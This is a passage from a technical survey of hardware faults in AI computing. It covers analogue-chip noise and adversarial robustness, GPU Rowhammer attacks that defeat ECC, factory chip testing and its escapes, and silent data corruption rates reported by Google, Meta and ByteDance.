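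The method adds no training time, but it helps much less on chips with little noise. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robustness rose only from 48.1% to 51.8% at a σ_train of 0.3, but from 58.6% to 86.5% at 0.5. The tests simulated random noise that averaged zero, so they represent a chip that becomes noisier, but not the steady loss of conductance that drift causes.

### Large language models

Retraining becomes impractical for very large models. Chowdhury and colleagues studied mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many alternative blocks ("experts") and sends each token to only a few of them. They tested OLMoE, with 7 billion weights, and DeepSeekMoE, with 16 billion, both of which have 64 experts per layer.

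The method needs no retraining because it runs the most sensitive parts of the model on a digital chip. These include the parts that process every token, such as attention, which together contain only about 5% of the weights. In OLMoE, running just the attention blocks on analogue hardware (3.9% of the weights) did more harm than running seven-eighths of the experts there (81.5% of the weights). The method also moves some experts to the digital chip, starting with those that have the largest weights, as measured by the norms of their neurons. Under the formula fitted to the phase-change chip, large weights have the largest errors.

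The table shows OLMoE's average accuracy on eight language tests, with programming noise at the level given by the fitted formula and at 2.5 times that level.

| Digital part | Accuracy, normal noise | Accuracy, 2.5 times the noise | Tokens per second | Tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 63.17% | 63.17% | 4,220 | 11 |
| None | 61.05% | 49.74% | 768 | 23,949 |
| Parts that process every token | 62.02% | 56.71% | 49,781 | 124 |
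| The same, plus an eighth of the experts | 62.38% | 58.60% | 24,924 | 62 |
| The same, plus a quarter of the experts | 62.50% | 59.60% | 14,514 | 36 |

At the normal noise level, the fully analogue model lost only about 2 points, and the mixed versions recovered between half and two-thirds of that. The fully analogue model produced about 2,270 times as many tokens per joule as the digital one, but protecting it by moving just 5% of the weights to a digital chip reduced this advantage to about 12 times. The mixed versions were also much faster than either the fully analogue or the fully digital one.

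Converter error had little effect on accuracy when only the experts were analogue. With 8-bit converters, it lowered DeepSeekMoE's accuracy from 61.28% to 61.03% in that case, but to 55.04% when the rest of the model was analogue too.

These results come from simulation, although the formula for programming noise is based on a real chip. Each result is an average over 32 random samples, which is too few to estimate the accuracy of the worst 1% of chips. The noise model describes the weights just after programming and leaves out drift, so the same chip could be less accurate a day or a year later.

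## Adversarial inputs and deliberately caused faults

Random tests estimate how often a chip fails by chance, so they can miss rare failures that an attacker could search for. In simulations of analogue memory, Yan and colleagues searched for harmful sets of small errors and found some that did far more damage than any of the random sets. Such sets are rare, but that is not reassuring if an attacker can choose the errors.

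An image has too many slight variations to test them all. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 brightness values, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. If each value can stay the same or move one step up or down, the image has about 10^1,465 versions, which all look alike to a person. A network might classify a million random versions correctly even if many others would fool it. In *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) searched within this one-step limit for versions that would fool a small image classifier, and its accuracy fell from 92.44% to 19.64%.

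### Attacks on the input and attacks on the hardware

With an adversarial input, the chip works correctly and the model gives the wrong answer. For an image *x* with the correct label *y*, the attacker looks for a change *δ* that makes the loss *L* as large as possible while altering no value by more than a small limit *ε*:

$$\max_{\delta}\ L(x+\delta,\,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_i|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

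Given an adversarial input, a fault-free copy of the chip would give the same wrong answer, so comparing the output with a golden run wouldn't reveal the attack. In a hardware attack, the input is normal and the attacker makes the chip or its memory produce an error. Comparing the output with a golden run would expose that error. To cause it, the attacker may need to run a program on the victim's machine.

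Attacks on the input also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate the gradient, which shows how each small change to the image affects the loss. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and has to search by trial and error or train a substitute model.

Analogue chips complicate white-box attacks because the weights in the chip differ slightly from those in the model file. An input altered just enough to fool the model in the file may not fool the chip.

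### IBM's test on a phase-change chip

Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, tested this idea on a real chip, which they describe as the first experiment of its kind. IBM's chip has 64 cores and stores about 4.2 million weights in phase-change memory. The team ran ResNet9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and compared five versions of it:

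| Version | Accuracy without attack | Where the team calculated the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, floating-point software | 88.42% | Same version |
| Network retrained with noise, floating-point software | 87.80% | Same version |
| Retrained network, digital accelerator with 4-bit weights | 86.56% | Same version |
| Retrained network, software model of the analogue chip | 84.85% | Same version |
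| Retrained network, analogue chip | 84.31% | Software model of the chip |

The team used three attacks: projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient, and Square and OnePixel, which search without it. OnePixel changes only a tiny part of the image. They inspected the altered images by eye and excluded attack settings strong enough to change what an image showed.

An attack's success rate was the share of a version's correctly classified images that it got wrong after the attack. For all three attacks, this rate was lowest on the analogue chip, followed by the digital accelerator, the retrained network and the original network. The paper shows these rates only as curves.

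This measure leaves out images that the chip misclassified before the attack, so it makes a less accurate chip look slightly better. If an attack succeeded on 80% of the digital accelerator's correct images, the accelerator would still classify 17.3% of all images correctly. The analogue chip would do better only if the attack succeeded on less than 79.5% of its correct images.

Part of the robustness comes from training. *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (2025) reports that training a network for device imperfections significantly improves its robustness, even with limited knowledge of which imperfections the hardware will have. But such training can't explain the chip's advantage over the digital accelerator, because IBM's team loaded the same retrained network onto both.

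Lammie and colleagues used the software model of the chip to find out which noise helped, switching on one source at a time and adjusting it until it lowered accuracy by 5%. Noise added to the output of the memory array protected the network better than noise in the weights. It made no difference whether the noise occurred once, during programming, or afresh in each calculation. They attribute the protection to the size of the noise and its type (whether its effect depends on the input), and say that its location hardly matters. But in their tests, all of the weight noise and none of the output noise had an effect that depended on the input, so the tests can't separate type from location.

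The protection also comes with lower accuracy. Weight noise alone had to lower accuracy by about 5% to match the chip's robustness, and noise that lowered it by only 1% or 2.5% helped much less. In simulations of drift, the network tended to become more robust over a week while its ordinary accuracy fell from 87.06% to 80.87%.

### Does noise only hide the gradient?

A defence can make the gradient misleading without removing the inputs that fool the model. Attackers who rely on the gradient then fail, but others may still find those inputs. Researchers call this gradient masking or gradient obfuscation, and it has a bad reputation as a defence. Roy and colleagues cite a 2018 paper titled *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security*.

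Supporters of analogue chips have themselves given this explanation. Bhattacharjee and Panda (2020), in *Rethinking Non-idealities in Memristive Crossbars for Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, attribute the robustness of such chips to gradient obfuscation. (A crossbar is an analogue memory array.)

Roy and colleagues tested how much protection remains once the attacker has the hardware. They simulated crossbars of resistive memory and attacked ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in percent for the least exact of their three crossbar designs, with the limit *ε* in brightness steps.

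| Attack | Digital | Crossbar, attacker unaware of it | Crossbar, attacker has the same design |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.44 | 88.34 | 88.34 |
| White-box, *ε* = 1 | 19.64 | 54.98 | 28.84 |
| White-box, *ε* = 2 | 0.51 | 17.22 | 1.87 |
| Black-box with substitute models, *ε* = 4 | 18.91 | 30.35 | 1.27 |

At one step, hardware access cut the crossbar's advantage from 35 points to 9. In the black-box attack, the crossbar did far worse than the digital version. On ImageNet, the white-box advantage fell from 9.9 points to 0.4. *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars* (Tao, Roy and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up from the same group at Purdue University, also reports that hardware access "significantly diminishes" the gain.

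Lammie and colleagues answer the objection in two ways. First, Square and OnePixel don't use gradients, so hiding the gradient can't explain why they failed more often on the chip. Second, the team attacked the chip directly with PGD and OnePixel on 1,000 images, assuming an attacker who could read the inputs to every layer and estimate the weights the chip had actually stored. These attacks worked better than those calculated on the software model, but less well than the same attacks on the digital accelerator.

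Attacks run directly on the hardware being tested give stronger evidence, because an attack without gradients can also fail when the attacker prepared it on different hardware. Roy and colleagues' simulations show this with Square. When the attacker could query only a digital copy of the network, the crossbar kept 71.18% accuracy, against 9.29% for the digital version. When the attacker queried the crossbar itself, a matching design had 66.60% accuracy and the digital version 67.50%, so the crossbar no longer had an advantage. The second comparison used a larger *ε* but only 30 queries instead of 1,000, because simulating the crossbar was slow. IBM's team didn't run Square directly on the chip, and OnePixel can change very little of an image.

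The IBM result is therefore good evidence that the noise does more than hide gradients from an attacker who doesn't know the hardware, but weaker evidence about a determined attacker with physical access to the chip. The two groups' results may also differ because they involved different kinds of error. Phase-change cells add noise that varies randomly from run to run, which an attacker can only average out. Roy and colleagues simulated errors that are fixed for a given input and set of weights, so an attacker can learn them.

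### What a fair test must include

The attacks have to run on the chip under test, or at least on hardware of the same design, because a poor imitation can make the chip look much safer than it is. When Roy and colleagues calculated white-box attacks using a different crossbar design from the one under attack, the most exact crossbar kept 43.45% accuracy. An attack that ignored the crossbar altogether reduced its accuracy to 17.56%.

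A fair test also needs a strong attack that doesn't use gradients, with enough queries to have a chance of succeeding. On a noisy chip, the tester should repeat the measurements, since averaging several runs gives a better gradient estimate than a single run. An average success rate can understate the risk if an attacker can submit the same image many times, because only one attempt has to succeed.

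The choice of digital baseline can determine the result of a comparison. The digital version should have had the same training, as in IBM's test, and any simple defence that would reduce accuracy by a similar amount. Tao and colleagues tested adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered images, and which they call the most effective defence. On crossbars, networks trained this way lost about twice as much accuracy on unaltered images as normally trained networks did. Against white-box attacks, the crossbar added 5 to 10 points of accuracy, but only when the attack was stronger than the one used in training. These attackers didn't know about the crossbar, so the gain might shrink if they had access to the hardware.

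Attacks that Lammie and colleagues made from the software model also fooled the real chip, though less often, so an attacker can do some harm without the victim's individual chip. Their further argument that an attack made for one noisy chip is specific to that chip, and so would be useless against thousands of others, is therefore only partly convincing.

### Quantised digital chips

Digital chips that round numbers coarsely can also resist some attacks. The same network was more robust on IBM's digital accelerator, which uses 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, than in floating point. Roy and colleagues reduced the input images to 4 bits on otherwise exact digital hardware. Under the one-step white-box attack, accuracy was 55.29%, about the same as on the least exact crossbar, and accuracy on unattacked images was higher (89.84% compared with 88.34%). An analogue chip may therefore offer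 no more protection than simply reducing the precision of the input.

But the attacker in that test didn't know about the rounding. Rounding is deterministic, so anyone who knows the chip's arithmetic can predict it and allow for it when preparing the image. Lammie and colleagues cite earlier research in which attacks on such systems were sometimes more effective.

For the same reason, robustness measured in software should carry over to a digital chip if the software reproduces the chip's arithmetic exactly. Exact reproduction is difficult because matrix units from different vendors round differently, as Khattak and Mikaitis found. Both groups simulated their digital hardware, so neither tested whether the results hold on a physical digital chip. For the analogue chip, IBM's software model predicted the success rates well for attacks calculated on the model, but it did not predict the extra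 harm from attacks calculated on the chip itself.

### Attacks on GPU memory

Rowhammer is a weakness in modern memory chips in which activity in one row of cells can flip bits in a neighbouring row, even one holding another program's data. Researchers had studied it for years in the memory of ordinary processors. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first such attack on an NVIDIA GPU, an RTX A6000 workstation card with GDDR6 memory. The attack reduced one model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, Tom's Hardware reported. The attacker needed only the ability to run a program on the same GPU, without any access to the model.

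Hu, Brown and colleagues note in *GDDRHammer* that the Toronto team tested a single GPU, and its attack flipped only eight bits. A random flip in a weight usually does a model little harm, but an attacker can target a bit whose change ruins the model.

In a July 2025 notice, NVIDIA advised customers to switch on error-correcting codes (ECC) and said the researchers had shown that ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem" (quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026). The advice covered workstation and data-centre GPUs from several generations, including Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. AMD likewise said in its bulletin *GPUHammer* that ECC would help to protect its GDDR6 products.

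This was reasonable advice for the attacks known at the time. Three later attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, went beyond damaging a model and gave the attacker control of the host computer. *GPUThor* (2026), a later paper from the Toronto group, reports that ECC was still enough to stop all four attacks.

GPUThor defeats error-correcting code (ECC). The researchers confirmed bit flips on four NVIDIA workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The Hacker News reports that in a one-day test on an A6000 with ECC on, the attack caused 11 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct and one that it didn't detect. Each detected error stopped every program on the card until someone reset it. The researchers also gained full control of the host computer despite ECC. The published loss of model accuracy was measured using GPUHammer with ECC off, and the one undetected error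 shows only that a similar loss is possible with ECC on.

ECC gave incomplete protection because its designers planned for rare, scattered errors. The codes on these cards can treat three wrong bits in a protected block as one and "correct" the data to another wrong value. Radiation will hardly ever flip three bits in the same block before the chip corrects the first, but an attacker who can cause enough flips will eventually get several in one block. With ECC off, the four cards had at least 72,000 flipped bits per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the 2025 attack. Among these flips, the team found 387 blocks with two wrong bits and two blocks with three.

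ECC still helped, since it turned most of the errors it couldn't correct into visible failures instead of silent ones. NVIDIA continues to recommend it, but no longer by itself. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among researchers, summarises the company's August 2026 notice. It advises customers to:

- combine ECC with the hardware isolation that limits which parts of the host's memory a GPU can reach, which can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host
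- watch for ECC errors and unexpected GPU resets
- review who shares a GPU with whom
- use data-centre products where they need higher assurance.

A driver update doesn't fully solve the problem. The researchers say a complete fix needs new hardware, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

The Next Web also reports that the researchers found no flipped bits in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which most large AI chips use, or in the newer GDDR7. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because GDDR6 seemed barely vulnerable in 2025, and within about a year a better attack raised the number of errors more than a thousandfold.

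### Which attacker a result applies to

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, at least on the hardware tested. A failed attack is harder to interpret because a better one might succeed. For the same reason, the accuracy measured under an attack is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. A lower limit would require a proof that covers every permitted input.

A manufacturer can therefore support a claim such as "this network kept 50% accuracy on this chip under these attacks, from an attacker who could query the chip 1,000 times". None of the tests above supports the broader claim "robust to adversarial inputs". The evidence that analogue noise protects a network is strongest for attackers who prepare their images on digital hardware and can't query the chip. In the simulations, most of that protection disappears when the attacker owns the same chip, though in IBM's experiment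 some of it remained for one small network and two attacks.

To attack a GPU this way, an attacker has to run code on the card, so a company that runs only its own trusted programs on its own GPUs faces much less risk than a cloud provider whose customers share GPUs. A test that injected random bit flips with ECC on would have underestimated the cloud provider's risk, because the flips that defeated ECC were neither rare nor independent.

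## Factory tests and the defective chips they miss

Chips can also return wrong results without any attack, because of manufacturing defects that factory tests missed. In Google's data centres, such chips are at least ten times as common as industry targets allow.

### Scan testing

A chip's logic gates lie between flip-flops, most of which test equipment can't reach directly in normal operation. Designers therefore add wiring that can connect the flip-flops into long chains, and a scan test uses these chains in four steps:

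1. The tester shifts a pattern of 0s and 1s into the chains, one bit per clock tick, until every flip-flop holds a chosen value.
2. It returns the chip to normal operation for one clock tick, or two if the test is about timing. The gates process the pattern, and the flip-flops store the results.
3. It shifts the results out, usually while shifting in the next pattern.
4. It compares them with the results that a simulation predicts for a fault-free chip, and rejects the chip if they differ.

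Engineers can therefore treat a circuit with internal memory as if it had none, as the blog Computer Architecture Today explains. They can ignore the long sequence of operations that would normally bring the circuit into a particular state.

Automatic test pattern generation (ATPG) software chooses the patterns. It starts from a fault model, such as the stuck-at model, and looks for a pattern that would expose each possible fault. Suppose the output of an AND gate is stuck at 0. A working AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so the pattern has to set both inputs to 1. It also has to set the other inputs of the gates further along so that the wrong value reaches a flip-flop. The same pattern usually exposes many other faults, which the software can remove from its list.

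Fault coverage is the share of faults in the fault model that the test patterns detect. Angione, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Hardware-AI at the Cloud*, generated patterns for a floating-point unit. These patterns detected 98.59% of the stuck-at faults but 94.94% of the transition faults, in which a signal changes too slowly. Running random calculations as well raised coverage to 99.40% and 96.09%.

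### Why 99% coverage doesn't mean 99% detection

Even if the fault model were perfect, 99% coverage might not be enough. Tahoori (2010), in *Quality Models and Yield Analysis*, derives the share of defective chips among those that pass. Suppose a chip has *n* places where a defect could occur, each with probability *p* and independently of the others, and the tests cover *m* of them. The yield *Y*, the share of chips without defects, is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A chip passes if it has no defect in the *m* places covered, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)^*m*. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the share of passing chips that are good. With coverage *C* = *m*/*n*, the defective share is therefore

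$$DL = 1 - Y^{\,1-C}$$

At 90% yield and 99% coverage, the defective share of shipped chips is 1 − 0.9^0.01, or about 1,050 defective parts per million (DPM). At 50% yield and the same coverage, it is about 6,900 DPM. To stay at 200 DPM, a manufacturer would need 99.8% coverage at 90% yield and 99.97% at 50% yield. Yield falls as chips get bigger, so large AI chips need especially high coverage.

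The formula isn't exact. In an experiment with a Motorola processor, it predicted 14,454 DPM for tests with 96.6% coverage, but the actual figure was 8,471. Defects tend to cluster, so a chip with one defect often has several, and the tests have more than one chance to catch that chip.

A bigger problem is that *C* should be the share of real defects that the tests detect, but engineers know only the share of modelled faults that they detect. In *Faulty Function Extraction for Defective Circuits*, Nigh, Purdy and colleagues examined 989 failures from a 14-nanometre test chip, each apparently due to a single defect. They simulated modelled faults at each defect's location and compared the predicted errors with the real ones. In 99.4% of cases, no stuck-at fault matched exactly. "Cell-aware" faults, which represent broken or joined wires inside a gate, failed to match in 95.7%.

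The mismatch seems to have grown as chips have shrunk. Nigh and colleagues collected these figures from four studies:

| Year | Manufacturing process | Defects that didn't behave like stuck-at faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 15,000 nm | 20.2% |
| 2001 | 130 nm | 63.1% |
| 2008 | 90 nm | 80.0% |
| 2022 | 14 nm | 99.4% |

The studies come from different companies and may not have used the same criteria, but the change is very large.

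Tests still caught all 989 defects, because a pattern designed for one fault also exercises the circuits around it. Engineers call this fortuitous detection. It removes most defective chips, but the coverage figure doesn't measure it. The 989 failures also can't show how often it misses a defect, because they don't include chips that passed every test.

### Burn-in and system-level tests

To catch what scan tests miss, manufacturers add system-level tests and burn-in, which stresses the chip with heat and high voltage.

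A system-level test puts the chip on a circuit board with memory and other components, and runs ordinary software. In *Exploring the Mysteries of System-Level Test* (2021), Polian, Anders and colleagues give the example of starting an operating system and several demanding applications. If the system crashes or behaves incorrectly, the chip fails the test. Such a test can expose defects that depend on how parts of the chip work together. In some reported cases, a faulty connection between two modules caused errors only when the temperature difference between them exceeded a threshold.

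The test takes several minutes, much longer than earlier tests, and needs special equipment. Some manufacturers save money by combining it with burn-in. Manufacturers can also reduce the cost by predicting from earlier measurements which chips are likely to fail and testing only those. In a study of 230,000 chips, this cut the test cost of a production lot by up to 7%.

Nobody has a good way to calculate the fault coverage of a system-level test, because engineers would have to simulate billions of clock cycles for every possible fault. They choose software that resembles real use without knowing what share of defects it would catch.

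### Google's data on test escapes

Mitra and colleagues compare about 5,000 DPM at Google with an industry target of 100–500 DPM or less. Both figures cover a chip's whole life, including early-life failures. The 5,000 is an estimate, because Google replaces most suspect chips without a full diagnosis. Manufacturers found no fault in 36% of returned chips. If the same share of Google's suspect chips were healthy, the remaining 3,200 DPM would still be more than six times the upper end of the target.

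About 1,000 DPM are known to cause silent data corruption (SDC). The rate varies widely among Google's 11 computing platforms, which use chips from several vendors:

| Generation | SDC-causing chips on each platform (DPM) |
|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | 318; 653; 1,175 |
| 2 | 794; 1,097; 1,605 |
| 3 | 345; 495; 1,096; 1,857 |
| 4 (newest) | 625 |

Newer chips go through more factory testing but show no clear improvement. The comparison is imperfect because defects in older platforms have had more time to appear. All the figures are lower limits, and a low figure may only mean that Google tests that platform less thoroughly.

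Google added checks to thousands of training jobs, covering 1% of their running time, and measured a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours on accelerators known to be defective. CPUs known to cause silent data corruption produced 820,000 per billion hours in system-level tests.

Mitra and colleagues call such errors frequent, and they are more frequent than radiation errors, but they are rare for a factory test. If errors came at random moments, averaging one every 45 days, an hour of ordinary training would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing a typical defective accelerator. Factory tests can improve the odds with patterns and conditions that provoke errors, but they last only minutes. The sample may also be missing chips that make errors even less often, because nobody has found them.

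For one widely used server platform, Google recorded how it found the defective machines:

| Method | Share | Defective machines per million |
|---|---|---|
| Tests after installation, before any real work | 12% | 479 |
| Later tests, in idle time or with the machine offline | 29% | 1,099 |
| System health signals, such as suspicious crashes | 49% | 1,886 |
| Checks in users' software | 10% | 393 |

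Google therefore found 88% of these machines only after they had gone into service, even though the earlier tests lasted a few days. Each row counts only machines that the methods above it had missed, so the shares can't be used to rank the methods. Users' checks might have caught many more machines if they had come first. The figures may also differ for AI accelerators.

Google sends fewer than 10% of its defective chips back to the manufacturers for diagnosis, with these results:

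| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer couldn't reproduce any error | 36% |
| The chip failed a test that it had originally passed (early-life failure) | 29% |
| The manufacturer found a gap in its tests and closed it | 18% |
| The manufacturer knew of the gap but had no successful test yet | 10% |
| The chip suffered damage on the way | 7% |

Google chooses chips that look worth investigating, so these shares may not apply to defective chips in general. Some of the 36% in the first row were probably healthy, because when a group of chips fails together, Google may have to return the whole group. Others may have had defects that the manufacturer missed, because manufacturers often can't run the software that caused the error.

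The share of early-life failures is also uncertain. Semiconductor Engineering's *Silent Data Errors Still Slipping Through The Cracks* reports a belief that about 80% of SDCs come from chips that were already defective when they left the factory. Of the 57% of Google's returned chips that were diagnosed, only about half had left the factory defective. The two figures cover different sets of chips. Some of Google's other diagnosed chips may not have degraded at all, since a chip with an intermittent defect can pass a test and later fail it.

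### Why defective chips pass

Limited test time is the simplest explanation for why some defective chips pass factory tests. Test equipment is expensive, so manufacturers keep each chip on it for as short a time as possible. The equipment also has limited memory. Polian and colleagues note that manufacturers sometimes drop test patterns that detect only a few faults, knowingly leaving gaps in coverage.

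Marginal defects make the shortage of time worse because they cause errors in only part of a chip's permitted range of voltage, temperature and frequency. A common cause is a weak transistor or poor connection that slightly delays a signal. Suppose a clock cycle lasts 500 picoseconds and a defect adds a delay of 30 picoseconds. A signal that normally takes 300 picoseconds still arrives in time, but one that normally takes 480 arrives too late. To detect the error, the tester has to send a signal along the affected path under conditions that make it arrive late. An engineer at the test-software company Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that some defects appear in the cold and others in the heat. Testing every combination of ten voltages, ten temperatures and ten frequencies would mean running each test 1,000 times.

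The fault models used for timing tests are also too simple. The transition model assumes a large delay in one place. In a real chip, random variation can make many transistors a little slow, and the small delays add up along a path. Polian and colleagues expect this to matter most in chips that save power by running at very low voltage, which greatly magnifies the effect of the variation.

Factory tests can also miss chips that will fail early in life, because a chip that still works correctly will pass even a perfect test of its current behaviour. Burn-in is meant to expose the weakness in advance, but Google's returns show that it doesn't always do so.

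Manufacturers also learn too little from the defective chips their tests miss. Diagnosing a returned chip takes many engineers several months and often fails. Without a diagnosis, manufacturers can't tell which fault model or test condition was missing.

### Scan tests or system-level tests

System-level tests catch some defective chips that passed scan tests, but engineers disagree about why. Angione and colleagues say that conventional scan tests can't detect silent errors. Scan patterns may put a circuit into states it never reaches in normal use, and they don't test how its parts interact at full speed. Polian and colleagues add that ATPG software may wrongly classify a fault as untestable where two parts of a chip run on different clocks. They also describe failures that occur only when the whole system is running, such as those involving memory access or power management.

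Mitra and colleagues reply that there is little evidence that scan tests with the right patterns and conditions would miss these chips. The objection is fair, because today's scan tests rely on poor fault models and cover few operating conditions. But it doesn't show that better scan tests would catch these chips, and it is hard to see how they could reproduce a failure that depends on other components.

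The strongest argument against relying on system-level tests is that nobody knows what they miss. When a set of tests found fewer and fewer defective chips, Google's engineers often took this as a sign that the tests were thorough, but further tests then found many more. An engineer at Siemens, which sells scan-test software, also told Semiconductor Engineering that system-level tests are very expensive to develop.

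Past experiments haven't settled the matter. Many of them used system-level tests to decide which chips were defective, so they didn't count defective chips that those tests also missed. Academic researchers have avoided this problem by building chips that they could test exhaustively, but these were smaller and simpler than commercial chips, and few of them were defective.

Manufacturers use both kinds of test. Polian and colleagues say no one is seriously discussing dropping scan tests, and Computer Architecture Today recommends improving both.

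### Better scan tests in the data centre

Data-centre operators can test a chip for hours, so one remedy is to repeat scan tests in the data centre. In a method called CASP, the system stores compressed test patterns and the expected results in flash memory outside the chip. Extra circuits load the patterns into one part of the chip and check the results while the other parts keep working. Operators can update the patterns when they learn about new kinds of defect. Mitra and colleagues, citing a 2013 thesis, report that the method adds 1% to chip area and 1% to power use, and reduces performance by 3%. Amazon, Intel and NVIDIA have built versions of it into products, which shows that it is practical but not how many defective chips it finds.

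Repeating the factory's test patterns should help mainly with early-life failures. It could catch chips like the 29% of returned chips that failed a test they had once passed. A chip that shipped with a defect has already passed those patterns and would probably pass them again under the same conditions.

New test patterns might catch more defective chips. In *PEPR*, Li, Nigh and colleagues propose a method that doesn't assume how a defect behaves. Software divides the chip's layout into small overlapping boxes, each three layers deep, and identifies the piece of circuit inside each one. The test then applies every possible combination of inputs to that piece. A piece with five inputs needs 32 combinations, but testing a whole chip this way would be impossible. For a design with 18.7 million gates, the software reduced 12 billion pieces to 1.3 billion distinct ones in less than an hour.

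The team examined test records from more than 30,000 defective 14-nanometre chips and calculated how many each approach would be certain to detect, without relying on luck:

| Approach | Defective chips accounted for |
|---|---|
| Stuck-at faults | 4.8% |
| Cell-aware faults | 8.2% |
| Every input combination for each single gate | 83.4% |
| Every input combination for each region (PEPR) | 100% |

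Most of the improvement comes from trying every input combination for each gate. Testing regions adds the last 16.6 points, because a defect can involve wires from more than one gate.

The 100% is less impressive than it looks. The method's first settings didn't account for 47 of the chips, and the team then adjusted the settings using those same chips. All the chips had failed existing tests, so the result doesn't show that PEPR would catch chips that currently escape. The team didn't apply the new patterns to any chips. The analysis covers only defects whose effect doesn't depend on timing or earlier inputs, which excludes many marginal defects. PEPR may need 10 to 100 times as many patterns, which is too many for a factory but possibly acceptable in a data centre.

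### Repeating instructions

*ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) is a compiler tool that improves system-level tests by turning ordinary programs into tests. Most programs have no built-in way to check their results, so ITHICA duplicates many of a program's instructions and compares the results of the two copies. A-QED uses a similar idea to find design bugs before manufacture.

A permanent defect can affect the same instruction differently from one run to the next, because the result can also depend on what the processor has just done, the voltage and the temperature. In 24% of the errors that ITHICA found on a group of confirmed defective servers, the two copies gave different wrong results.

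The team tested ITHICA on more than 3,000 of Google's CPU servers that were suspected or known to be defective, and it identified 100 as defective. In programs that already checked their own final output, ITHICA found errors on 89 servers, 39% more than the 64 found by the existing checks. It found the other 11 defective servers using ordinary programs that had no such checks.

Repeating arithmetic instructions and comparing every result made the programs take 2.22 times as long on average. Comparing only every eighth result reduced this to 1.56 times, and the test still found every server on which the full version had detected more than one error. Because a defective chip keeps making errors, a test can miss most of them and still identify the chip. A more thorough version for memory instructions made programs about 42 times slower, but it found two servers that the other versions missed.

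The experiments also help explain why short factory tests miss defective chips. For each confirmed defective server, the team isolated the instructions that had gone wrong and ran them in a loop for 100 hours, using the inputs that had caused the errors. A single instruction reproduced the error on only one server, and a short sequence reproduced it on one other. On the rest, the errors seemed to depend on the longer program around the instruction. A manufacturer that receives a defective chip without the original program may therefore have little chance of seeing it fail.

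ITHICA can't detect a defect that always gives the same wrong answer, which may be why the existing checks found six servers that it missed. It also has no measure of coverage. On six of 20 servers that had already failed one of Google's or the vendor's tests, neither ITHICA nor the existing checks found any error. All the servers were chosen because other tests or warning signs had flagged them, so the results can't show how many defective machines ITHICA would find in the whole fleet.

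Vavelidou and colleagues didn't test AI accelerators, where repeating a calculation may reveal fewer defects. A CPU constantly changes the order and place in which it executes instructions, so the repeat often runs under different conditions. A systolic array sends the same numbers through the same cells in the same order, so a defective cell might well repeat the same error. Running the repeat on different cells would avoid this, but the team's results don't show how many more defective accelerators it would reveal.

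## Defective chips found in working data centres

A defective chip can pass every test before deployment, and its operator may learn of the defect only when a job goes wrong. Companies that train large AI models have published some figures on how often this happens.

### What the reported rates count

Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Over 54 days, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes six of these stops to silent data corruption (SDC). That is one every nine days, or about one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. The paper groups SDC with "suspected" hardware problems, so some of the six may have had another cause. The count excludes errors that didn't stop training.

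Google's *Gemini* (2023) says that SDC can be expected to affect training "every week or two", but doesn't give the number of TPUs. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives measured rates for a later model. Google repeated about 0.25% of the training steps because something looked suspicious, and 6% of the repeats revealed a real hardware error. That is about 0.015% of all training steps, or one in 6,700.

In 2025, Meta put the rate of silent errors at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for radiation-induced errors in the past. It did not give a time period or any data. Its silent-error rate is close to Google's estimate that 1,000 chips per million cause silent data corruption.

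| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 6 in 54 days | Interruptions that Meta attributed to SDC |
| *Gemini* | 1 every week or two | Events that Google expected to affect training |
| *Gemini 2.5* | 0.015% of steps | Steps that Google repeated and found to be wrong |
| Meta | 1 in 1,000 | Faults per device, over an unknown period |

These figures are compatible. If one chip in a thousand is defective, Meta's 16,000 GPUs would have included about 16 defective ones. Some could have caused several interruptions each, and others could have made errors that nobody noticed.

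Later papers don't always separate hardware failures from other interruptions. Meta had a confirmed or suspected hardware problem about every four hours, but Zheng and colleagues write that it had a hardware failure every 2.78 hours. That figure is the interval between interruptions of any kind, including 47 planned ones.

### ByteDance's 23 defective GPUs

Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters. Thirteen had disrupted a training job, and the other ten had failed stress tests based on real training workloads.

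Burn-in before deployment exposed only 25% of the confirmed cases. Another 25% were found within two months of deployment, another 10% by six months and the remaining 40% after about a year.

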